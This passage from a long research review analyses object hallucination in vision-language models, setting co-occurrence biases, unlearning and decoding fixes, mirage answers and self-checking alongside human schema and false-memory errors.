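False objects tend to appear late in a caption, so position also predicts them. Lu and colleagues tested this by deleting one sentence at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, which average five or six sentences. With nothing deleted, 51.0 percent of the captions contained a false object. This fell to 49.8 percent without the first sentence, 47.0 percent without the third and 37.0 percent without the fifth.

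However, position is hard to separate from co-occurrence. By the fifth sentence, a caption has named many objects, each with its own list of associates, so a false object is more likely to be on one of those lists by chance. This affects Datta and Sundararaman's figure of 20 percent, because they counted a match with any earlier object. A fair base rate would be the match rate among absent objects that the model could have named at the same point in the caption.

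### Pictures from the training set

Models can also make errors about pictures they were trained on. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* introduced POPEv2, a benchmark made from 500 photographs in COCO's training set. The researchers covered one object in each photograph with a black rectangle and asked models whether that object was in the image, once with the original and once with the covered version. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 95.4 percent of the visible objects and 51 percent of the covered ones.

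Answering yes may be a reasonable guess here. A person who sees a lead running from someone's hand to a black rectangle might also say there is a dog. The researchers therefore made a second set from photographs outside COCO's training set, and LLaVA-1.5 got a higher F1 score on it. The visible objects in a photograph could give equally good clues to what is behind a rectangle in both sets, so the extra errors on familiar photographs suggest that the model has partly memorized them. But the researchers made this comparison only for LLaVA-1.5.

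The paper also reports that LLaVA-1.5's training captions contain hardly any false objects, but the model's own captions for the same pictures contain many. The model therefore did not just copy errors from its training captions, at least for the kinds of object that CHAIR counts. When a picture showed a remote control, a bed and a person, the model's final layer scored "TV" and "laptop", which were both absent, higher than other absent objects. Co-occurrence predicts this pattern, though the result comes from a single picture.

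The researchers then tried to remove the bias by unlearning. Their method, Obliviate, has the model caption its training images again and compares the result with the correct labels. It cuts out the phrases that contain false objects and trains the model to make them less probable:

loss = ordinary loss on correct answers + α × log probability of the false phrases

Minimizing this loss lowers the probability of the false phrases, while the first term keeps the model able to write normally. The number α sets the strength of the unlearning. Training changes only the language modelling head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each token and holds about 2 percent of the parameters.

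The published scores are enough to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) on POPEv2 before and after unlearning.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95% → 82% | 51% → 16% | 1.7 → 1.9 | −0.9 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88% → 92% | 6% → 8% | 2.8 → 2.8 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 92% | 22% → 10% | 2.5 → 2.7 | −0.5 → −0.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 95% → 85% | 36% → 10% | 2.0 → 2.3 | −0.6 → 0.1 |

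Sensitivity rose slightly in three of the four models. The criterion changed more, moving close to zero in all four, so the effect was mainly to reduce the models' bias towards one answer. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image fell from 46.7 to 34.7 percent. Newer models had less room to improve, and Qwen2-VL-72B's share fell only from 15.4 to 15.2 percent.

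Making a model's own false phrases less probable should reduce these errors whatever their cause, so the improvement does not prove that training statistics caused them.

### Counts from real pretraining data

Most of these studies count objects in COCO, whose annotations are public. COCO is only a small part of a vision-language model's training data, and developers seldom publish the rest, so the counts are a proxy for the full training statistics, which outsiders cannot see.

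Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, avoided this problem by using versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images. They calculated PMI for pairs of the 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times in the captions. Then they generated pictures of 200,000 pairs, each with an object for CLIP to identify and an accompanying item. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points higher for the top 5 percent of pairs by PMI than for the bottom 5 percent.

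They also edited real photographs by pasting in a small picture of another object. Accuracy on the main object was about 10 points lower when the two objects were unlikely to appear together than when they were likely to. This is close to an experiment on co-occurrence itself, because only the added object changes.

To test whether the effect carries over to a full vision-language model, Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on top of their CLIP model. The more strongly the words in a question were associated, the more often this model said yes, with a correlation of 0.77. They interpret this as a bias that operates regardless of what the image shows. But they calculated the correlation only for questions whose correct answer was yes, so it describes how often the model was right to say yes. To conclude that PMI in the pretraining data predicts false reports, we would need the same calculation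 for questions whose correct answer is no.

One of their results supports using counts from a stand-in dataset. The ordinary LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public. Counts from LAION-400M predicted its accuracy on open questions about as well as they predicted the accuracy of the version trained on LAION-400M, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.62. Large collections of web images probably have similar statistics. The result gives less support for using counts from COCO, which is much smaller and covers far fewer kinds of object. Counts from captions can also miss objects, since people often don't mention the chairs in a picture of a table.

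### How to test a prediction

An error can have several causes, but each predictor implies a different way to make the error go away.

| Predictor | Example of an error | Change that should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | A chair beside a table | Cover the table |
| Overall frequency | A person in an empty street | Ask about something rarer that fits equally well |
| Wording of the question | A cap whose logo the user asks about | Ask whether there is a cap |
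| Position in the caption | A vase in the last sentence | End the caption sooner |
| Poor vision | A television where there is a microwave | Supply a larger, clearer picture |

The first of these changes reverses the design of POPEv2, which covers the object the model is asked about and leaves visible the objects that usually appear with it. If covering the table stops the model from reporting a chair, and covering an unrelated object of the same size does not, then the table was causing the hallucination.

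The studies above mostly explain errors after finding them. A proper test would predict them out of sample, meaning on data that played no part in making the predictions. Researchers would first fit a formula to a model's errors on one set of images, for example:

log odds of a false report = b0 + b1 × log frequency + b2 × total PMI with the objects present + b3 × position + b4 × visual resemblance

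They would then fix the weights b0 to b4 and apply the formula to new images. The formula would have to give a probability for every absent object, including the many that the model never reports, because the 98 percent figure has no base rate without them. The new images should also include kinds of object that were not in the first set, so that the formula could not succeed just by capturing this model's tendency to say "chair".

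The last step is to compare the forecasts with simpler ones. If the full formula does no better than frequency alone, co-occurrence adds nothing to the forecast. If adding PMI clearly improves the forecasts for equally common objects, the model's errors follow from which objects appeared together in its training pictures. None of the studies above ran this test.

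## How closely do model errors match human schema errors?

The people who reported books in the office were answering from memory, while the model that reported an oven in the kitchen still had the photograph as input. A fair comparison would test people with the picture in view or after only a glimpse of it, or test models without access to it.

*The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) argues that a multimodal model answering a question about an image is in a similar position to a person taking a standard test of short-term visual memory. The person studies an image and hears the question only after the examiner takes the image away, so they have to store it without knowing what will matter. The model's vision encoder also turns an image into tokens without reference to the question, and the decoder works from those tokens.

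But image tokens don't fade as human memories do. If the encoder registered the bare wall where an oven might stand, that information is still available at the last word of the caption, even if the decoder makes less use of it by then. If the encoder missed the wall, the decoder lacks the information from the start. The closest human parallel is therefore the brief viewing in Biederman and colleagues' 1982 experiment, rather than recall after two days. This comparison also raises the dispute over whether a scene changes what people see or just what they report.

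### False memories when the list is still there

Language models made fewer schema errors than people on word lists that stayed in their input. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave six open text-only models 12 themed lists, then asked about 168 words, one at a time, to test whether the models recognized which had been listed. People wrongly accept unlisted words that link the items on such lists about 70 percent of the time. Gemma2-9B accepted 20 percent of these words and Llama3.1-8B 7 percent, while the three largest models accepted 1 percent or less. Qwen2-7B accepted about a third, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so the theme made no difference. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models encode a list more reliably than human short-term memory does. The models could also refer back to the lists while answering.

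GPT-4.1 did show a small effect. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) found that it recognised every studied word and accepted 11.4 percent of linking words, compared with 5.3 percent of other unstudied words. With eight lists and one linking word for each, 11.4 percent is about one wrong answer per run. Roediger and McDermott's participants accepted as many as 81 percent of linking words, yet Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as highly consistent with the human effect. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every linking word.

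The same model made many more errors on material with no theme. It read 980 made-up pairings of objects and places and then judged 1,960 pairs, half of them new combinations of the same objects and places. When each object had appeared with only one place, it accepted 17 percent of the false pairs. When each had appeared with 20 places, it accepted 53 percent. False alarms also rose from 13 to 65 percent during the test. The published rates imply that sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.8 to 1.9 and the criterion (c) from −0.3 to −1.4, so the model increasingly answered "old" to anything familiar. These errors resemble remembering a real object in the wrong place more than adding an object because it fits the scene.

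A system that keeps only the meanings of words makes the human error much more often. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) converted 24 lists into vectors with a text-retrieval model and counted a test word as "old" if its vector was close enough to those of the studied words. With a cut-off that rejected every unrelated word, the system still accepted 58.3 percent of the linking words. The paper compares this with a human rate of about 55 percent, but that rate is for recall. The system's task is closer to recognition, where the human rate is higher, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, the result shows that similarity in meaning is enough to produce the error, as Deese's association tables had suggested.

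None of these experiments gave people and models the same test. In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose one that uses misleading cues to long-term memory. They expect language models to confabulate more when the prompt is vague.

Pictures, unlike words, can be used to test for boundary extension, which Helene Intraub and Michael Richardson described in 1989. People remember a close-up photograph as showing more of the surroundings than it did. A model makes a similar error when it names a plausible object just outside the frame, but CHAIR and POPE don't separate this error from naming any other false object.

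### Objects in the wrong scene

If a model behaves like a person who has only glimpsed an image, it should rely more on the scene when an object is less clear. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18,395 images based on COCO photographs without people or animals. A program removed one object, such as a laptop in an office, and painted in another of similar real-world size, whose name was closely, moderately or hardly related to the name of the scene. As a control, it sometimes painted in another object of the original kind. Six models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters then had to name the object at given coordinates.

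The researchers also added random noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole image. The table gives approximate accuracy across the six models.

| Object in the picture | Object clear | Moderate noise on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or another of the same kind | 80% | 50% |
| New, closely related to the scene | 50% | near 0% |
| New, moderately or hardly related | 40% | near 0% |

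Noise on the surroundings had a different effect. As it increased, the models got better at naming objects that did not belong, so the mismatched scene had been interfering with recognition. When noise completely covered an object of the same kind as the original, a clear scene helped the models name it.

Scene fit explains only part of the drop in accuracy in the first column. Accuracy fell by 30 points when the laptop was replaced with another object that suited an office, and by only another 10 when the new object did not suit one. Accuracy was as high for repainted laptops as for the originals, so the editing did not cause the drop. Perhaps the new objects, which came from a broader catalogue, were harder to name.

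The accuracy scores also don't show whether a model saw an object or guessed it. When noise hides a laptop on an office desk, a model can answer correctly just by naming something offices usually contain. Hollingworth and Henderson raised the same objection to the 1982 experiment.

The models' failures are better evidence. With moderate noise, their answers for new objects were further from the truth when the surroundings were clear than when noise covered the whole image, as would happen if a clear scene suggested a wrong answer. Merlo and colleagues conclude that the models named objects typical of such a scene. These schema-consistent errors became more common as the visual evidence got worse.

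The COOCo study also draws a parallel with human gaze. People look longest at objects that fit a scene very well or very badly, and LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B paid least attention to objects that fit moderately well. But as fit increased from 0 to 1, the model's attention fell until about 0.76 in COOCo and 0.66 in a second dataset, made up of unedited photographs, and rose only after that. It therefore mainly paid more attention to objects that did not fit. The result comes from one very small model, and attention inside a decoder is not equivalent to human gaze.

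### How much of a scene does one object imply?

A model that reports an absent oven because it has recognised a refrigerator may first have to infer that the scene is a kitchen. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested this kind of inference with LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B. They took 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene and replaced everything around each object with grey.

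Both models chose the right scene about 97 percent of the time when given the whole photograph. LLaVA chose correctly 58.6 percent of the time and InternVL 53.4 percent when given only the object, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Both models were more accurate at classifying the scene as indoor or outdoor (93.8 and 85.0 percent), as people are.

In model tests by Vilas and colleagues, three properties of an object made the right scene easier to infer: its frequency (the share of such scenes that contain it), its specificity (the share of pictures with the object that show that kind of scene), and its size. Specificity mattered most, and an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Wiesmann and Võ had found in 2023 that the same properties predict how well people infer a scene. Vilas and colleagues relied on those results instead of testing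 people themselves.

Frequency and specificity together show how one object can lead to another. If the two objects are independent once we know the scene, then:

p(oven given refrigerator) = sum over scenes of p(scene given refrigerator) × p(oven given scene)

Suppose that 90 percent of pictures with a refrigerator show kitchens and that 70 percent of kitchens have an oven. Counting only kitchens, a picture with a refrigerator then has a 63 percent chance of including an oven (0.9 × 0.7). The experiment supports the link from refrigerator to kitchen but did not test whether the models then report an oven.

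However, the models do not seem to derive all their answers from a single schema. When LLaVA misidentified the object, it still chose the right scene 41.8 percent of the time. The scene it chose could plausibly contain the object it had named in only 62 percent of trials, compared with 84 percent for InternVL. The direction of a context effect can also depend on the model. When objects appeared in the full scene instead of against a grey background, the share that LLaVA identified fell from 71 to 62 percent, while InternVL's rose from 76 to 91 percent.

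### People and models with the same picture in view

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had people and models describe the same pictures, without asking either to rely on memory. They used 200 images, half from COCO and half film frames of complicated social situations. Twenty people described each image, and another group voted for the best description, which became the standard for the rest. The researchers then measured how similar in meaning the descriptions from nine models, dating from 2017 to 2025, were to this standard.

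On the film frames, the four older models did worse than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions. The five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the highest-ranked. The newer models did about as well on 100 other pictures that had never been online, so they had not simply memorised the films.

One older model had added a frisbee to a scene without one, but the newer models hallucinated very few objects on either set of images.

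This result is less impressive than it sounds because the newer models were instructed to write one sentence and leave out objects that did not help to explain the scene. A model following those instructions should leave out an oven in the background. A one-sentence caption also lacks the later part of a longer caption, where false objects are most common. The older models did not get these instructions, although their captions were short too.

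The researchers also defined hallucination narrowly. When a model mistook a wall lamp for a second gun, they counted it as a recognition error rather than a hallucination. They classified only the models' errors, so we don't know how often the human descriptions included objects that weren't there, or whether people and models added the same ones.

One remaining difference was that the newer models sometimes relied on different parts of an image than people did, even when their descriptions were accurate. The researchers tested this by covering a third of each image at a time and measuring how much the descriptions changed. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) also found that people and models consistently differed in which objects mattered most to a description, across 19 open and commercial models.

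Harder tasks still produce many errors. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on questions about several images at once. Average accuracy was 36.1 percent, and the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, reached 64.4 and 63.1 percent. These questions test whether a model can track which object is in which image, as well as whether it invents objects.

The strongest models in these comparisons date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Models of that generation rarely invent an object when describing one picture in one sentence, but they may still do so in long descriptions.

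### Describing a picture that does not exist

Frontier models can also describe images they were not given. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and sent them to models without any images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details over 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence, most of the models described such details 90 to 100 percent of the time.

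The researchers distinguish this "mirage effect" from hallucination. A model that hallucinates a chair in a photograph gets a detail of a real image wrong. In a mirage, the model responds as if the user had provided an image when there is none, and every visual detail follows from that mistake. Because there is no visual evidence, a stronger prior or a weaker encoder cannot explain the error. The model fails to detect that it should not answer, though its answer may still be correct if the question contains enough clues.

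The details of a mirage also vary more than a schema would suggest. When three models were asked which celestial object an image showed, one said Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro said a missing newspaper was in Spanish, but at a lower reasoning setting it said Chinese. These answers are arbitrary enough to fit the *Nature* paper's definition of confabulation, whereas most of the false objects in LLaVA's captions recurred when the prompt changed.

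Mirages aren't always typical of the world, either. For each of five kinds of medical image, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times without providing the image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. Perhaps it has learned from medical images in textbooks and exam questions, which more often show disease. In this test, the prompt also falsely stated that the user had attached one image.

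The headline rates depend on the scoring method. The researchers used GPT-5 as the judge and counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Mirages were less common in the companies' own apps than through their programming interfaces, until the researchers stated in the prompt that there was an attachment. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 93.8 percent on a test of whether models avoid inventing missing context, compared with 80.8 percent for the best earlier model.

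Models can score well on benchmarks even when their answers are mirages. Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when they got no images, though some of that accuracy came from chance. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions that the researchers describe as having four options, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0 percent with images and 47.9 percent without them, or 63 percent of its original score. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share it kept to 45 percent.

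GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it behaves as if it had an image. They did not examine the models' internal workings, and the change in instructions could have affected the answers in other ways.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. The researchers labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. Simple classifiers could partly predict this label from the decoder's activations while the image was present, with accuracies of 75 and 72 percent on radiology questions. The researchers found no such signal in the vision encoder.

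They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and another in which it forms an internal representation of false visual content and answers from that. The second would be closer to the human error, but they present this distinction as a hypothesis. Their label is also imperfect, because a model may give the same answer with and without a picture when the picture shows exactly what the question led it to expect.

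### The same error or the same computation?

People and models can make the same error for different reasons. A common computation is more likely if their errors also change in the same way when the evidence or the expectation changes. Brains and decoders could share that computation without working alike in detail.

| Feature | People | Models | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report absent objects that fit the scene | Yes | Yes | Common outcome |
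| Rely more on expectation when evidence is weak | Yes, as memory fades | Yes, when noise hides an object | Probably a common computation |
| Infer a scene best from large objects that are frequent in it and specific to it | Yes | Yes, in two models | Possibly a common computation |
| Accept unstudied words that match a list's theme | Often | Seldom, with the list in the input | Common outcome at most |
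| Respond least to objects that fit moderately well | Yes, in gaze and some memory tests | Yes, in one small model's attention | Common outcome |
| Rely on the same parts of a picture | Mostly, by definition of the test | Not always | Not fully shared |
| Lose the evidence over time | Yes | No, while it stays in the input | Not shared |
| Describe a picture that nobody supplied | Not tested here | Often | No human comparison |

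The second row is the strongest evidence that people and models share a computation, because Merlo and colleagues varied the visual evidence experimentally. But any sensible way of combining expectations with weak evidence would produce that pattern, and none of these studies measured both people's and models' expectations for the same pictures. The match on scene inference is weaker evidence, because people and models may simply have learned the same facts about which objects belong in kitchens. A stricter test would be to show people COOCo's noisy images for a fraction of a second and check whether they give the same wrong names as the models at the same noise levels.

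## Why do self-checks and decoding fixes leave plausible errors in place?

Researchers have tried several ways to correct a model's answers without retraining the model. Contrastive decoding subtracts the answer the model would have given without a clear image. Other methods change the attention weights or the hidden states, which are the vectors each decoder layer passes to the next. The simplest approach is to ask the model to check its answer.

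### Subtracting the expectation

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice on the same text, once with the real image and once with a noisy, blurred or blank one. Each run gives every possible next token a logit, a raw score that the model turns into a probability. The method then combines the two:

corrected logit = (1 + α) × logit with the real image − α × logit with the degraded image

The number α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Without a clear image, the model should have little to rely on except its expectations. For example, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Watch Closely* that, with a blank image, changing the start of the sentence from "In this picture" to "On the road" greatly raised the score of "car".

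Suppose the answer without an image exactly matches the model's prior. The formula then becomes:

corrected log odds = log prior odds + (1 + α) × log likelihood ratio

So the subtraction leaves the prior in place and, when α is 1, counts the evidence from the image twice. In the earlier example, the prior odds of a chair were 4 to 1 and the image favoured its absence by 3 to 1, so the combined odds were 4 to 3 and the model wrongly answered yes. Counting the evidence twice changes the odds to 4 to 9, and the model answers no. But if the image favoured absence by only 3 to 2, the corrected odds would be 16 to 9 and the error would remain. If the encoder had mistaken something else for a chair, the correction would make the error worse.

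In practice, degrading the image does more than reveal the prior, because it also makes LLaVA-1.5-7B more likely to answer no (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025, *The Mirage of Performance Gains*). Subtracting that tendency pushes the final answer towards yes. The table shows hit and false-alarm rates calculated from the paper's published scores for visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds noise to the image. GQA is a second collection of photographs.

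| POPE questions | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random lures | 87.1% → 88.6% | 76% → 85% | 2% → 8% | 2.7 → 2.5 | 0.7 → 0.2 |
| GQA, co-occurring lures | 80.9% → 78.0% | 85% → 91% | 23% → 35% | 1.8 → 1.7 | −0.1 → −0.5 |

VCD increased false reports in both sets. Accuracy rose on the COCO questions only because the model had been missing many objects that were present. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced similar gains.

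*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the correction from visual contrastive decoding (VCD) depends on the object being absent. The study used 9,000 POPE questions and compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's 257 false "yes" answers with its 3,453 correct "yes" answers. VCD raised the log odds of "yes" by an average of 3.32 for the false answers and 3.60 for the correct ones. A simple classifier could tell from the eighth layer onwards whether the object was present, but the run on the noisy image contained much of the same information, so subtracting it cancelled much of the signal.

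Adding the same constant to the log odds of every answer raised accuracy from 85.49 to 86.86 percent, more than any of the three contrastive methods tested did, even though a constant contains no information about any particular image. The constant was chosen using the same questions, which inflates its measured accuracy.

One of the three, self-introspective decoding (SID), did distinguish somewhat between false and correct answers, raising the log odds of yes by 1.61 for false answers and 3.11 for correct ones. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this difference because whether the object is absent explains less than 3 percent of the variation in the correction. But that share is small partly because false answers are rare. SID still pushed most false answers further towards yes.

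Contrastive methods also discard any token less than β times as probable as the top one. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA assigns "yes" a probability of 8.8 percent and "no" 91.2 percent. Sampling from these probabilities produces the wrong answer, "yes", 8.8 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12 percent, so the rule discards "yes" and the output is always "no", as it would be under greedy decoding.

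This rule seems to explain most of the improvement in captions. Bendre and colleagues measured the share of captions with a false object in three models:

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut-off rule only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
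| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding, which needs no second run, did best in all three. Replacing VCD's correction with random noise lowered LLaVA's rate from 57.2 to 51.4 percent.

### Fewer errors or fewer objects?

Methods that change attention or hidden states often reduce errors by making the model mention less. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six correction methods on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, all with about 7 billion parameters. Two methods were contrastive, two adjusted attention and two changed hidden states.

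On CHAIR, the share of captions with a false object correlated with object recall at 0.73. On AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucination correlated with coverage of the real objects at 0.70. Methods that produced fewer errors thus tended to leave out more of what was there. The two contrastive methods, VCD and M3ID, instead increased both errors and coverage. These correlations are rough because they rest on at most 21 data points, from three models run with six methods and ordinary decoding.

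Two methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucinations on CHAIR without losing recall, which shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Both come from Fazli's group, so an independent test would be useful.

The six methods did not reliably improve other visual skills. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image, each method raised the average score of at most one of the three models. AGLA, which adjusts attention, raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science and technology score by 10.4. Scores for perceiving fine detail, which should improve if a model is using the image better, rose by more than a point in only two of 18 cases.

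Sandhu and colleagues targeted particular attention heads, the units within each layer that compute separate sets of attention weights. They looked for heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose attention to the image fell around false objects, then switched candidates off one at a time to see which affected the errors. This left 32 of the 1,024 heads. If these heads give the image a share g of their attention that is below 8 percent, the method lowers the logit of every object word by:

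penalty = 10 × (0.08 − g)

Because the penalty is the same for every object word, it cannot make "sink" more likely than "oven". It only makes the model less likely to name any object at that point. The penalty is at most 0.8, which lowers the odds of an object word relative to a non-object word by about 55 percent. A strongly expected object can still appear despite that reduction, as the false oven did in the kitchen caption.

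Across 400 images, the penalty alone lowered the share of captions with a false object from 37 to 31 percent without shortening the captions. Adding a small trained adapter to the same heads lowered the share to 23 percent, but average caption length fell from 61 to 30 words and object recall fell from 78 to 70 percent. Training randomly chosen heads the same way did not help.

With the study's 128-token limit, ordinary captions averaged 84 words and 51 percent contained a false object, compared with 44 words and 21.5 percent for the full method. Ordinary captions cut off at 64 tokens averaged 50 words, and 28 percent contained a false object. By this rough comparison, shorter captions could account for most of the 30-point improvement at the 128-token limit, but probably not all of it.

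A more selective correction may avoid this trade-off. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) uses a verifier to check each object mention as the model writes and intervenes only on mentions the verifier rates as high-risk. This reduced the CHAIR score on AMBER by 43.6 percent while keeping 99.6 percent of the original coverage of real objects. The method does not rely on the model's own confidence, which can be high for an absent object that fits the text.

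### Why a second look may find nothing

A model that checks its own caption normally uses the same image tokens and learned expectations as before. Repeating the calculation adds no evidence, so odds of 4 to 3 in favour of a chair stay at 4 to 3. The caption can also strengthen the error, because the model now reads "a table and a chair" before it answers. If those words double the prior odds, the odds rise to 8 to 3. A close-up that provided new evidence of 3 to 1 against the chair would lower them to 8 to 9, and the model would correct itself.

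Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly by asking them to count parts of familiar things in altered pictures, such as the stripes on an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models answered correctly about unaltered pictures but were right about only 17 percent of the altered ones, and 76 percent of their answers matched the usual version of the thing shown. Asking them to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little.

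These errors concern numbers more than absent objects, but they show how an expectation can persist even when a model is asked to check its answer. The encoder may have preserved the evidence needed to correct them. A classifier using the output of LLaVA-OneVision's encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95 percent of the time, while the full small model did no better than chance.

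A warning about the specific error may work better, as it did for people with some word lists. In *CounterCount* (2026), the accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6 percent on ordinary pictures to 49.5 percent on pictures with unusual counts. Telling the models that counts might be unusual made them rely more on the image. But the warning might only have made them reluctant to give the usual number. Ruling that out would require showing that the warning leaves accuracy on ordinary pictures unchanged.

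Models can also write that they are checking an image without really using it. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about a picture, then replaced it with a similar one with a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the reasoning and had the model continue.

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when it saw only the second picture, but 34.1 percent when the second picture replaced the first. When a user asked it to re-examine the image in a new turn, with the old reasoning still in the conversation, accuracy returned to 85.4 percent. The user's request increased attention to the image much more than the model's own sentence did.

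That is a good reason to put the request in a separate turn. But most of the test pictures were diagrams and exam figures whose differences were clear to people. Looking again at an unchanged kitchen photograph may not help if the model had weak evidence about the oven the first time.

### When a user builds on the false claim

Users can make an error harder to correct by treating it as true. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with six-turn conversations about photographs. The third question assumed a false detail, the next two built on it, and the last told the model to look closely at the image again. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

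| Model | First question | Fifth question | After the request to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 9% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 11% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 65% | 76% |

Most models could still use the image after giving answers that contradicted it. How much they recovered is uncertain because the question changed each turn, and the wording of the last one also hinted that something was wrong. Seven decoding fixes, including one by Jiang and colleagues, changed the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL by no more than about two points on any turn.

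### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to notice an error but also more text to rely on. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared open reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a non-reasoning model. The reasoning models R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka paid less attention to image tokens and hallucinated more on the AMBER benchmark. Answers usually contained a false object when the chain did, and almost never when it didn't. False objects in the chain may cause those in the answer, but difficult pictures could also produce both.

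When POPE's lures are absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image, MM-Eureka's published scores imply that it said yes to only about 3 percent of absent objects but missed about 30 percent of present ones. After Fang and colleagues' training method, misses fell to about 26 percent, while wrong yes answers stayed at about 3 percent. The higher accuracy on these questions therefore came from finding more of the objects present, not from fewer hallucinations.

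More reasoning doesn't always help. On some of the altered pictures used by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose to about 40 percent as models reasoned for longer, then declined. The decline may partly be because models reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them.

### Evidence from outside the model

A separate object detector doesn't take the caption as input, so a false claim in the caption can't influence it. But when Peng and colleagues used a detector to filter every sentence, the captions still mentioned some objects that weren't in the images. Detectors make mistakes, and one trained on photographs similar to the captioning model's may have learned some of the same associations.

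Another option is to give the model a closer view. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) added boxes, crops and enlarged views to pictures that contradicted common expectations. Without these aids, GPT-5 was right 46.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 46.6 percent. Crops and enlargements improved both models but had weak or negative effects on several open models.

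The researchers had already located the relevant part of each picture, which a model would normally have to do itself. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini image tools, it used them on only about 30 percent of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

### Are plausible errors harder to correct than random ones?

There is little direct evidence, because none of these studies tested whether self-checking, a user's challenge or an outside detector corrects more implausible false objects than plausible ones in the same pictures. For decoding fixes, POPE allows a partial comparison. It asks about objects that are absent from a picture, and it scores randomly chosen objects separately from those that often appear alongside the objects shown. Ma and colleagues made this comparison for a method that subtracts the model's output for a blank image and also uses views of separate parts of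 the picture.

| Model and images | Accuracy, random lures | Accuracy, co-occurring lures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 88.7% → 90.1% | 81.1% → 83.3% | 7.6 → 6.8 |
| InstructBLIP, COCO | 87.0% → 89.2% | 80.0% → 82.3% | 7.0 → 6.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, COCO | 89.3% → 91.5% | 83.2% → 84.3% | 6.1 → 7.2 |
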